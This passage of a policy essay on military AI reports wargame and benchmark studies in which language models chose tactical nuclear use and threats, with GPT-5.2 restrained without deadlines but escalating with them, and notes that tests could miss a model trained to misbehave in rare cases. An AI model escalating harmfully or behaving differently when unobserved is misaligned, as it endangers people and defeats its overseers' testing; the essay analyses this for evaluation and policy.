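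*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment, in which three models played 21 games against each other over 329 turns. Each model led a nuclear-armed power. Every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The choices ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

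| Model | Wins against other models, no deadline | Wins against other models, with deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7% |

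The percentages are shares of the 14 times each model played, counting both sides of its game against itself. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side.

GPT-5.2 is the most worrying of the three for anyone who has to approve a model. Without a deadline, it was cautious and lost to both rivals. With a deadline, it escalated at least to tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won most of them. An official who had tested it only in open-ended crises would have approved it as a restrained adviser without learning how differently it behaved under a deadline. Each deadline was part of a particular scenario, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed to the change. If so, approving the model would be no easier, because the official would not know what to test for.

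Models can also be inconsistent on much simpler questions. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put 9,514 multiple-choice prompts to eight models five times each, and collected about 380,000 answers. On prompts about escalation, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8 and 23 percent of the time, and nearly always it was a threat. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of these prompts. This sounds worse than it is, because five out of five is a hard test. A model that gave its usual answer 85 percent of the time would pass it on about 44 percent of prompts:

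0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44

More seriously, on 24 percent of the escalation prompts, a model's five answers included both a nuclear and a non-nuclear option. The models chose nuclear options 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

Good behaviour on one subject was also a poor predictor of good behaviour on another. Claude never recommended using a nuclear weapon and was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it turned down arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. Gemini gave the steadiest answers on escalation, but it recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9 percent.

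Some of this is fairly easy to reduce. Elbaum and Panter reran part of Rivera's 14-day game with a small open-weight model, Mistral-7B, ten times per setting. When they lowered the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, from 1 to 0.01, the average escalation score fell by 48 percent. In a separate test at a temperature of 1, they added an instruction of fewer than 50 words to think about de-escalation. The score fell by 57 percent and nuclear actions disappeared. Jensen and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 1, so a military could probably get steadier answers than they did.

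Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They tested only one small model, which is weak support for that conclusion, and their score measured only escalation, not whether the countries achieved their aims. In Payne's games without a deadline, opponents exploited GPT-5.2's restraint, so an instruction that makes an adviser peaceful in every situation could make it a bad adviser. And if fewer than 50 words in a prompt can halve escalation, a contractor's careless edit might increase it by as much.

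### Objections to the simulations

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, think that people who read games between models as forecasts of war have misunderstood what wargames are for. Wargames put human players under pressure to find out how they reason, whereas games between models provide data about models. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) itself uses games between models, but recommends using them to generate hypotheses alongside history, expert surveys and experiments with people.

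Panda and Reddie also offer a plausible reason why models escalate. Models learn from the classic books on nuclear strategy and from governments' public statements. The books cover threats and resolve in much more depth than how to back down. In public, governments overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and they keep their doubts for private meetings.

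Their objection is sound against predictions about how a war would go, but much weaker when a ministry is choosing a planning assistant, because the ministry then needs data about models. If they are right about the cause, the tendency to escalate comes partly from pre-training, before any officer has written a prompt.

The LessWrong forum post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticizes a specific rule in Payne's game. To represent accidents, the game had a small probability of replacing a model's choice with a more aggressive one. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars happened this way, and Payne's totals still count them as GPT-5.2's, though the text explains this. Readers should therefore discount the 14 percent in the table, but not entirely, because GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

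None of these experiments included a commander who could question the advice and reject it, and neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave human officers the same decisions to make. Officers would disagree with one another too. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* says that no method can currently verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. No method can verify this for people either, but armies have long experience of supervising, overruling and replacing them.

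### What separation can still do

The strongest argument for keeping the tracks apart is that two organisations can use the same technology under different rules. The US Air Force's KC-135 tankers and many Boeing 737 airliners, for example, fly on versions of the same engine but have different inspectors, budgets and secrecy rules. Similarly, a near-term office could buy a commercial model and a long-term office could study the same model, and each could answer to its own managers and pass its own tests.

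The Pentagon has shown that it can delay a popular model's deployment. Officials said in December 2025 that ChatGPT would soon join GenAI.mil. In June 2026 OpenAI expected it to arrive in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived on August 31 after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). But the clearance it received, Impact Level 5, concerns whether a system can safely hold sensitive unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). It does not cover whether the model gives sound advice in a crisis.

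A planning assistant would need separate tests for that, run on the whole system, because instructions, documents and tools can all change how a model behaves. Jensen and colleagues recommend this for any configured system. They also warn that their findings apply only to the versions they tested, so a military that relied on such tests would have to freeze the approved version and repeat the tests before each upgrade.

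The nuclear benchmark takes 47,570 answers per model, which software could collect in days. Comparing a model with people takes much longer. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say a planning team needs a week or more to write one brief, so one team would need at least ten weeks to cover ten crises. The Pentagon's 30-day target for new models leaves time for the automated tests but not for the human comparison, unless several teams work at once or write their briefs in advance.

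A department can also separate authority by use, approving a general model for travel forms but forbidding its use in planning strikes. A drone's tracker has such a limit built in, but for a general model the limit is only a rule, because the software that fills in the form will also answer a question about bombing. Officials can make the rule easier to enforce by controlling which data the model can access and logging what people ask it.

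Suppliers also want a say in how their models are used. Claude never became available on GenAI.mil because Anthropic insisted on contract terms barring its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products from national security systems, and Anthropic sued. If both tracks had depended on Claude, the dispute over near-term uses would have interrupted the long-term research too.

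A military can hide its documents, its prompts and the software that connects the model to its weapons, but it can't hide a model that anyone can subscribe to. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, warns that rivals can harvest the reasoning of the public models beneath the Pentagon's systems without breaking into those systems, for example by training their own models on the public models' answers. Rivals can also search the public version for weaknesses that the military one may share.

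Separate budgets would keep urgent purchases from using up the research money, which is mainly what supporters want from them. Near-term spending would still support AGI development, since some of what the Pentagon pays for office software goes to companies trying to build AGI. The Pentagon is a small customer for those companies, so the effect is probably slight.

With all these measures in place, a military could stop an untested update from reaching a targeting cell overnight and keep secret files out of a model that the supplier sells to everyone. But one flaw could still appear on the same day in every tool that uses the model, and the military couldn't choose when more general AI arrived. If a supplier released a system that many people regarded as AGI, and the Pentagon met its 30-day target, office staff could be using it before the next meeting of the steering committee on advanced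 AI, which is required to meet only once every three months.

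## How does research pass between civil and military work, and who controls it?

Military research once supplied much of the technology in civilian computers. General-purpose models have mostly moved in the other direction, from companies to militaries. When research that one sector pays for affects another sector's technology or research spending, economists call the effect spillover. The direction matters for control because an agency that pays for research can usually set conditions on the result, while one that buys a finished model has to negotiate terms with the supplier. Courts and export officials can also change what the supplier may sell.

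### Siri and Claude

In 2003 DARPA started a programme called Personalized Assistant that Learns to develop software that would relieve officers and their staffs of routine work such as sorting email, arranging meetings and preparing briefings. SRI International, a research institute in California, led the largest project, CALO, which brought together some 300 researchers from about 25 universities and companies.

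In late 2007 SRI set up a company, Siri, to develop an assistant for consumers. Adam Cheyer, who had helped lead CALO, was one of the founders. Siri released an iPhone app in February 2010, and Apple bought the company two months later. Apple built the assistant into a new iPhone in October 2011, eight years after DARPA's programme began. SRI also adapted some of CALO's learning software for the Command Post of the Future, a system that army officers used to share maps and plans.

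Much of what passed from CALO to Siri was experience. Cheyer and his colleagues had spent years combining separate AI components into one assistant, and the Siri company applied that knowledge to a narrower set of jobs, such as booking a table or a taxi. Siri also depended on things CALO had not produced, including a popular smartphone and fast mobile internet. After buying the company, Apple decided how the assistant developed.

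Language models went the other way, from civil to military use. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large models, in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation. Anthropic released Claude to the public in March 2023, and US intelligence and defence agencies were using it by 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Claude took less than two years to reach military users, while CALO's ideas took eight to reach a phone from Apple. The comparison is slightly unfair to DARPA, since a finished product needs much less work than a research prototype.

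AI companies are often willing to sell to the military. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms, who regarded the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its contract rules. They wanted quick, flexible contracts that let them revise a product as they learned what users needed, while traditional defence contracts fix the requirements at the start. A defence ministry that wants more civilian AI may therefore get it by improving its contracts, which costs far less than a research programme.

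### Does defence research add to private research?

The Siri example doesn't show whether military research increases the total amount of research, because SRI's engineers might have built something just as useful if DARPA had never hired them. If the number of specialists is fixed in the short run, a ministry that pays for more research may only bid up their salaries and take them away from companies, an effect economists call crowding out.

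*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) is the main attempt to measure the effect. It uses data on 26 industries in 26 countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, from 1987 to 2009, and on about 12,500 French firms from 1980 to 2015. For both sets of data, it measures how privately funded research changed in the year after the government paid companies to do more research.

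A simple comparison could mislead because governments choose which industries to fund. If they favour industries that are already thriving, the subsidy will seem to work even if it does nothing, and if they rescue failing industries, a useful subsidy may seem worthless. The economists therefore predicted each industry's defence funding from the country's total defence research budget and the share that such an industry typically receives. The total depends largely on wars, elections and terrorist attacks, which have little to do with whether, say, chemical companies have promising ideas that year.

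Suppose aerospace typically receives 40 percent of defence research money and textiles 1 percent. If a war raises the total by $1 billion, predicted funding rises by $400 million in aerospace and $10 million in textiles. If private research then grows unusually fast in aerospace, but not in textiles or in other countries' aerospace industries, the defence money is a plausible cause. But a war also makes companies expect more orders for aircraft, which could lead them to do more research anyway. The economists checked for this in several ways, and found, for example, that military spending on things other than research did not have the same effect.

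Their preferred estimate from the international data is that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research led to 5.2 percent more privately funded research in the same industry the following year. The margin of error is wide, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.2 to 9.2 percent. Among individual French firms, the increase was 1.2 percent, and the evidence for it was weaker.

The effect in money varies even more, because 5 percent of a large private budget may be many times 10 percent of a small public one. In the international data, at average spending levels, each extra public dollar brought in $6 of private research. In US aerospace, where the government already paid for much of the research, about $3 billion of defence money in 2002 brought in roughly $1.9 billion of private research, or 64 cents per dollar. For the French firms, each public euro brought in 85 cents.

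Applied to AI, the international data implies an unrealistically high return on public research money. Webster puts US public research at $3.3 billion and private investment at $109 billion. With those figures, a 10 percent increase in public money would cost $330 million and bring in about $5.6 billion in private money, or $17 for every public dollar. But much of the private money pays for things other than research, and companies are racing to spend it whatever the Pentagon does. The international data also ends three years before deep learning took off.

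These results are much stronger evidence for research contracts with companies than for a state AGI laboratory. Moretti and colleagues counted only government-funded research that companies carried out. When they added public money for universities and government laboratories to the analysis, they found that money had no significant effect on private research.

Their evidence on scarce researchers is weaker. In the international data, government funding was associated with many more research staff but only slightly higher salaries, which suggests that people moved in from other industries or countries. But this was a simple correlation, and the more careful method gave results too imprecise to use. The data also cover ordinary engineers and scientists, while the enormous signing bonuses some AI researchers have received suggest that the supply of top researchers is close to fixed. A military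 AGI laboratory would need those researchers, so crowding out is a bigger risk for it than for an office that hires engineers to adapt existing models.

Rivals may also benefit from the spending. When one country's government paid for more research in an industry, private research in the same industry usually rose in other countries too, especially those with similar technology. Privately funded research had no such effect abroad, or even discouraged research by foreign competitors. Moretti and colleagues suggest the difference may arise because public money comes with a duty to publish or pays for more basic work. A military could keep its AGI research secret to avoid helping rivals, but its own country's companies would then lose much of the benefit. China isn't in the OECD, so the study doesn't show how much Chinese research would benefit.

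This does not make defence research a good way to enrich a country. US defence research spending rose by a third between 2001 and 2004, after the September 11 attacks, and the economists estimate that this added 0.005 percentage points to annual productivity growth. They did not compare defence research with other public research, which might raise productivity more.

### What happened with electricity

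Even a military that gains a new technology early may not benefit much from it if the civilian economy lags behind. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, argue this from the history of electricity. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology, which is an economist's term for something like steam power or the computer. Such a technology keeps improving, spreads to a great many uses and needs other inventions around it before it pays off. (A general-purpose model is one product, while a general-purpose technology changes a whole economy.)

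Organizations can take decades to benefit fully from a new technology because they have to change how they work. Factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit. The first industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing until the 1920s. The US Navy was also slow to absorb radio. It could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea.

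Ding and Dafoe's best evidence comes from Russia, whose military tried to bring about electrification itself. Before the First World War it sponsored research, trained scientists, pushed for a domestic electrical industry and bought more electricity than any other customer. It did well in a few areas, such as electric mines, which damaged two British ships in the Crimean War. In 1877 Japan sent a delegation to learn from the Russian mine school. But Russia had no leading companies in the field and few electricians, and it imported critical parts. In 1914, at the Battle of Tannenberg, one of its two main armies had 25 telephones. The Russians also lacked the skills to encrypt their radio messages, so the Germans intercepted their marching orders and took 100,000 prisoners.

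Russia was generally poorer than Britain, so its failure might have had little to do with electricity. To check, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which need a much smaller pool of skilled people. Russia nearly kept up there, with 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, some as good as any abroad. This makes general backwardness a less convincing explanation, although the test is imperfect because the submarines' propulsion was partly electrical and Russia depended on Germany for the engines.

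A separate military AGI effort could end up like the Russian mine school, with excellent skills in one area that the rest of the country can't adopt. Ding and Dafoe conclude that a military gains more from access to many competent AI engineers than from star researchers. Someone has to connect a model to ammunition records, test it on a particular ship and train the crew, and there are thousands of such jobs. This is a reason to fund engineering degrees and hire software staff before funding a frontier laboratory. It also helps explain why a country such as India might reasonably spend its limited money on civilian AI skills.

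Ding and Dafoe's timetable now looks too slow in one respect. They suggested in 2021 that if AI followed electricity's path, its main military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. Since then, GenAI.mil has spread through the Pentagon within months, and Maven has become central to a major air campaign. Ding and Dafoe could fairly answer that armed forces have adopted AI quickly but haven't yet reorganized around it, much as factories bought electric motors before changing their layouts to suit them.

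A more serious objection is that AI can do some of the rearranging. Models already write much of the software that connects other software, and AGI would by definition supply most kinds of mental labour, including the kind that electricians supplied for electricity. A country with AGI but few engineers might then escape Russia's problem, though it would still need factories, power stations and officers willing to change how they work. Electricity is only one case, and the argument that AGI will spread slowly also depends on a shortage of skilled people that AGI might end.

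### Google leaves Project Maven

A military that depends on the civilian economy also depends on what companies will agree to. Google was an early supplier of Project Maven's image-recognition software. In April 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking the company to stay out of "the business of war", and some resigned. That June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract, which was due to expire in 2019. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

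Project Maven continued with other companies. Google's employees changed the company's policy for several years, but the Pentagon lost one supplier among many, and each supplier then mostly contributed a separate piece of narrow software. Google removed the pledge on weapons from its principles in February 2025, and its Gemini model was the first on GenAI.mil that December. The Pentagon can replace a general-purpose model that staff use for many jobs, but doing so is harder than replacing a piece of narrow software.

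### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

When the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing GenAI.mil in the autumn of 2025, Claude was already in use on secret networks. The Pentagon had given the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The contract banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the software didn't enforce those bans, and Anthropic couldn't see what military users asked the model.

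Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions, but it kept these two bans and refused the "all lawful uses" term that the Pentagon wanted. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that surveillance law didn't account for what AI made possible. The Pentagon held that the law and the chain of command should determine how it fights. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, later said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. A commander could reasonably object to that arrangement.

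On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs and spies out of military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it.

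The formal designation followed on March 3, with a 180-day deadline for removing Claude from the department's systems. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach an agreement.

Anthropic (2026) told the federal appeals court in Washington that it had sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws to designate it a supply chain risk. On March 26 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked one designation, but on April 8 the appeals court left the other in force because it was reluctant to manage the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon reviewed its decision and reaffirmed it in June, as Miller (2026) reported in *US DoD reaffirmed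 Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*. The final rulings came within a month of each other.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 of the military code, from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Other actions under review | Trump's order to agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic | None of the wider bans |
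| Result | For Anthropic on nearly all claims | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Main reason | The government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and skipped required procedures | The Pentagon had enough grounds to see a security risk in keeping Claude in its systems |

The judges disagreed about what makes a supplier dangerous. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that it could. Anthropic cannot alter a model or shut it down after delivery. To change anything, the company has to supply a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, so its case depended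 on whether it could trust the company.

Two of the three appeals judges thought concerns about trust could be enough to justify the supply-risk label on Anthropic. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas said it might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Katsas's majority opinion held that the department "had ample support for its conclusion" about the risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), while Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

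The majority is right that ordinary tests might well miss a model that its supplier had trained to behave badly in some rare situation. But that is true of every supplier, and the government's conduct suggests that it wasn't very afraid of Anthropic. In April 2026 White House officials were discussing ways to work with the company on Mythos, its newest model at the time, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to use the model.

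Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the Pentagon's case better than Michael's memo did, arguing that a military can't plan properly if it relies on a model for critical work and the vendor keeps control over some lawful uses. That is a good reason to buy from another vendor, which the California court agreed the Pentagon could do. It is a much weaker reason to forbid an aircraft parts maker from using Claude in its accounts department, as Hegseth's announcement did.

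The rulings rest on different laws, so both can stand. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems under the 2018 act, even though the California court found the wider bans illegal. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. By late November the court had not announced whether it would. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

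Supporters of a state AGI laboratory can cite this dispute, since a government that owned its model wouldn't have to negotiate over how to use it. But a ministry can get most of the same protection by keeping several suppliers ready and building tools that let it switch models. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. The 180-day deadline gives a rough idea of how long officials thought a switch would take, which is a long time in a war. Having several suppliers would also help less if they all insisted on the same limits.

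The designation may also make companies more cautious about military work. Bowne's firms were attracted to the Pentagon before it had tried to cut an American AI company off from every defence contractor. Some may now accept whatever terms it offers, and others may decide the contracts aren't worth the risk.

### China's military-civil fusion

Chinese companies have much less freedom to refuse military work. Military-civil fusion, a national strategy since 2015, aims to make civilian industry, universities and the armed forces share technology, facilities and skilled people. President Xi Jinping chairs the commission that has overseen it since 2017. Officials promote it through state investment funds, joint laboratories, common technical standards and military contracts open to civilian firms. US officials have often described the strategy as giving the military automatic access to anything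 a Chinese company invents.

In *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued that the strategy was partly an attempt to copy American links between the Pentagon, universities and companies, and that results often fell short of the slogans. State-owned arms groups had close ties to the military and were reluctant to share its business with private firms, which struggled to get the necessary licences.

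Procurement records show that newcomers have since won more military business. A 2025 CSET study examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups and universities with military ties were still the biggest winners, but most of the organisations that won more than one contract were companies with no declared state ownership, many of them founded after 2010. So the military can now buy from a fairly wide civilian industry, which Ding and Dafoe would count as an important advantage.

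The notices don't show whether the products worked, and they leave out the most secret purchases, so spending is uncertain too. An earlier CSET study of 343 contracts put the Chinese military's AI spending at more than $1.6 billion a year. In *Eye to eye in AI*, Nurkin and Konaev (2022) took that figure as a sign that China's military was spending roughly as much on AI as the American military. The estimate predates ChatGPT and is a poor guide to spending in 2026. China's control over companies may also be a disadvantage, because engineers who can't refuse a bad requirement may hesitate to tell an officer that a system is failing.

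### Models that anyone can download

Foreign armed forces can also use a civilian model without the supplier's agreement. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers at Chinese institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a tool called ChatBIT on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. They trained Llama further on military conversations so it could help gather and process intelligence. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to stop someone who already had a copy of the model.

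A few days later Meta opened Llama to US national security agencies and their contractors. Its original ban had excluded these customers, who were the most likely to obey it. The Chinese researchers' paper described only an experiment and did not show that any unit had fielded ChatBIT. Their version of Llama was small and well behind the best models of the time.

The Chinese military no longer needs American models for such work. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the military's purchasing notices frequently mentioned China's own DeepSeek. If a Western company stopped publishing its model weights, that would do little to slow China but more to limit countries and armed groups that can't train a strong model and would rather not rely on a Chinese one.

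Open models can also help a military's own long-term research, because its staff can examine the weights directly. But anyone else with a copy can find any weakness they find.

### What export controls can stop

Governments have tried to control models much as they control weapons parts. The Biden administration issued a rule in January 2025 that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. It exempted models whose weights were already public. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

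In June 2026 the US government used export controls much more abruptly. An executive order that month created a framework, which it described as voluntary and not a licensing requirement, for companies to give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used its export powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

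The June action shows that export controls can work well against a company that keeps its weights private and runs the model on its own computers, because officials have only one firm to deal with, and it can cut off users everywhere. This also makes allies vulnerable. A British or Indian office that had built a planning tool on one of the withdrawn models would probably have lost the tool for almost three weeks, even though it had broken no rule and had no dispute with the supplier. Washington could interrupt Britain's early testing of American models in the same way.

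China proposed its own export controls on October 16, 2026. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on overseas computers, but foreigners could still use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers a simpler licence for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

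These exemptions are sensible, because Beijing can't recall a file that people have copied around the world, and Chinese companies gain influence when foreigners build on their models. But they also leave large gaps. A foreign military could send questions to a restricted model through its programming interface, if it was willing to let a Chinese company read them. It could also train its own model on the answers. Elbaum warned that rivals might do the same with American models.

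Chips are easier to control than models. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, though smugglers have gotten some through and the rules have changed several times. A shortage of chips limits how many large models a country can train and how many people can use them at once, but it does much less to stop an army from running a small open-weight model on a few machines.

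The Indian army could keep running a DeepSeek model it had already downloaded, even if Beijing refused a licence for the next version. The date of the download could therefore matter more than the rules in force when the army uses the model.

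## Why might running both tracks speed up an arms race?

The United States can fairly call its restrictions on chip sales defensive, and China can say the same of the export controls it proposed in October 2026, but each country's controls give the other a reason to spend more on AI. The two-track argument has the same difficulty, since its fourth premise is that a faster arms race would do less harm than not running both tracks. Theorists have worked out fairly precisely what would increase or reduce that harm.

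### Attack, defence and telling them apart

A security dilemma exists when the steps a state takes for its own safety make others less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the example of the Royal Navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to protect its shipping, but that fleet could also raid Germany's coast, stop its trade and cut off its colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, Britain objected that the German fleet could only be a weapon aimed at Britain.

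In Jervis's account, the severity of the dilemma depends on two things, one of which is whether attack or defence has the advantage. If defence does, a state can answer a build-up with a smaller one, for example by offsetting a dollar of enemy tanks with fifty cents of anti-tank missiles. The enemy then has less to respond to, and both soon stop. If attack has the advantage, each side answers with a larger build-up, and whoever strikes first may win.

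The second factor is whether rivals can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. In the 1970s, missiles on submarines could destroy cities in retaliation but were little use against the other side's submarines, so each superpower could build more of them without endangering the other's ability to strike back. Land-based missiles could also destroy the other side's missiles in their silos, so building more of them alarmed the other side whatever the reason.

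| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals cannot tell offensive from defensive preparations | The most dangerous case: arms races are likely and crises can easily become wars | A milder dilemma: states can often protect themselves without greatly threatening others |
| Rivals can tell them apart | Aggression is possible, but peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors and get some warning | The safest case |

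Jervis thought Europe before 1914 came close to the most dangerous case, largely because governments had misjudged the technology. They had seen Bismarck win wars quickly and easily, and expected the next one to be similar. That belief was enough to drive an arms race, even though trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage and countries could have made themselves safe by digging in.

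Military AI is hard to sort into offensive and defensive kinds. The drones that Admiral Paparo would use to hold off an invasion of Taiwan could also attack Chinese ports, and software that finds flaws in a country's own networks can find them in a rival's. AI probably favours attack in some tasks and defence in others. *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (Black, 2026) warns that AI could shift the balance between attack and defence and increase instability if governments don't manage it carefully.

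People have even less evidence about AGI. Some analysts fear it could remove a rival's ability to retaliate by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by running an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe both views in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and point out that even unfounded worries about a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

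Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, argues that fears of an AGI race rest on hype and on contradictory premises, which can support any conclusion. For example, the same book can predict both that AI will leave leaders unable to trust their best intelligence and that machines will kill with almost no uncertainty. Lindsay adds that AI companies and defence contractors profit from the alarm, and puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at "approximately zero". That estimate looks far too low after another year of rapid progress. Even if it were right, it would not rule out an arms race, because governments that believed the hype would still arm against each other, as governments did before 1914.

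### Why arms control works for some technologies

States sometimes escape a security dilemma by agreeing to limit weapons and checking on each other. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined 24 technologies, from early firearms to drones, to find out when such agreements work. They rated each technology by how easily an outsider can distinguish its military uses from its civil ones, and by how widely armed forces and businesses use it (its "integration").

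If a technology's military and civil uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely. If it is also highly integrated, close inspection is dangerous because inspectors will see much more than they came to check. States can usually cope when they face only one of these problems. The same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but an inspector there learns little about the country's tanks and aircraft, so governments have accepted intrusive nuclear inspections. Navies use ships for many purposes, but heavy guns and armour make a battleship easy to identify. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 therefore relied on each country's own intelligence and had no inspections.

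Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of both problems a "dead zone". States failed to agree limits on almost every technology in it.

Satellites moved into the dead zone gradually. In the 1960s they had few uses, and American intelligence agencies were confident that they could tell a Soviet scientific satellite from an orbiting bomb. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for verification. During the 1970s satellites took on many more civil and military jobs, and spacecraft became better at meeting one another in orbit. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators wanted to include the Space Shuttle. The Americans refused but struggled to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody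 could verify a comprehensive ban and that inspections might reveal too much.

In June 1979 the same two governments signed a treaty limiting long-range missiles, which were much easier to distinguish, so general hostility doesn't explain the failure.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone too. To tell a military AI system from a civilian one, inspectors might need access to its inner workings, which could also reveal a lot about other weapons and commercial products. They suggest that states try to limit how others use AI rather than which AI they possess, though states might then discover a violation only after it has done damage.

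The history of satellites suggests that each new military use of a general-purpose model, by integrating AI further into military operations, makes an agreement on more advanced AI harder to verify. Supporters of the near-term track seldom consider this problem. If the Pentagon's planning staffs, supply depots and targeting cells all run on the same data centres, it will be very reluctant to let a Chinese inspector into any of them. Narrow systems add less to the problem, since the tracking software on a drone reveals little about a data centre.

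### What a rival can see

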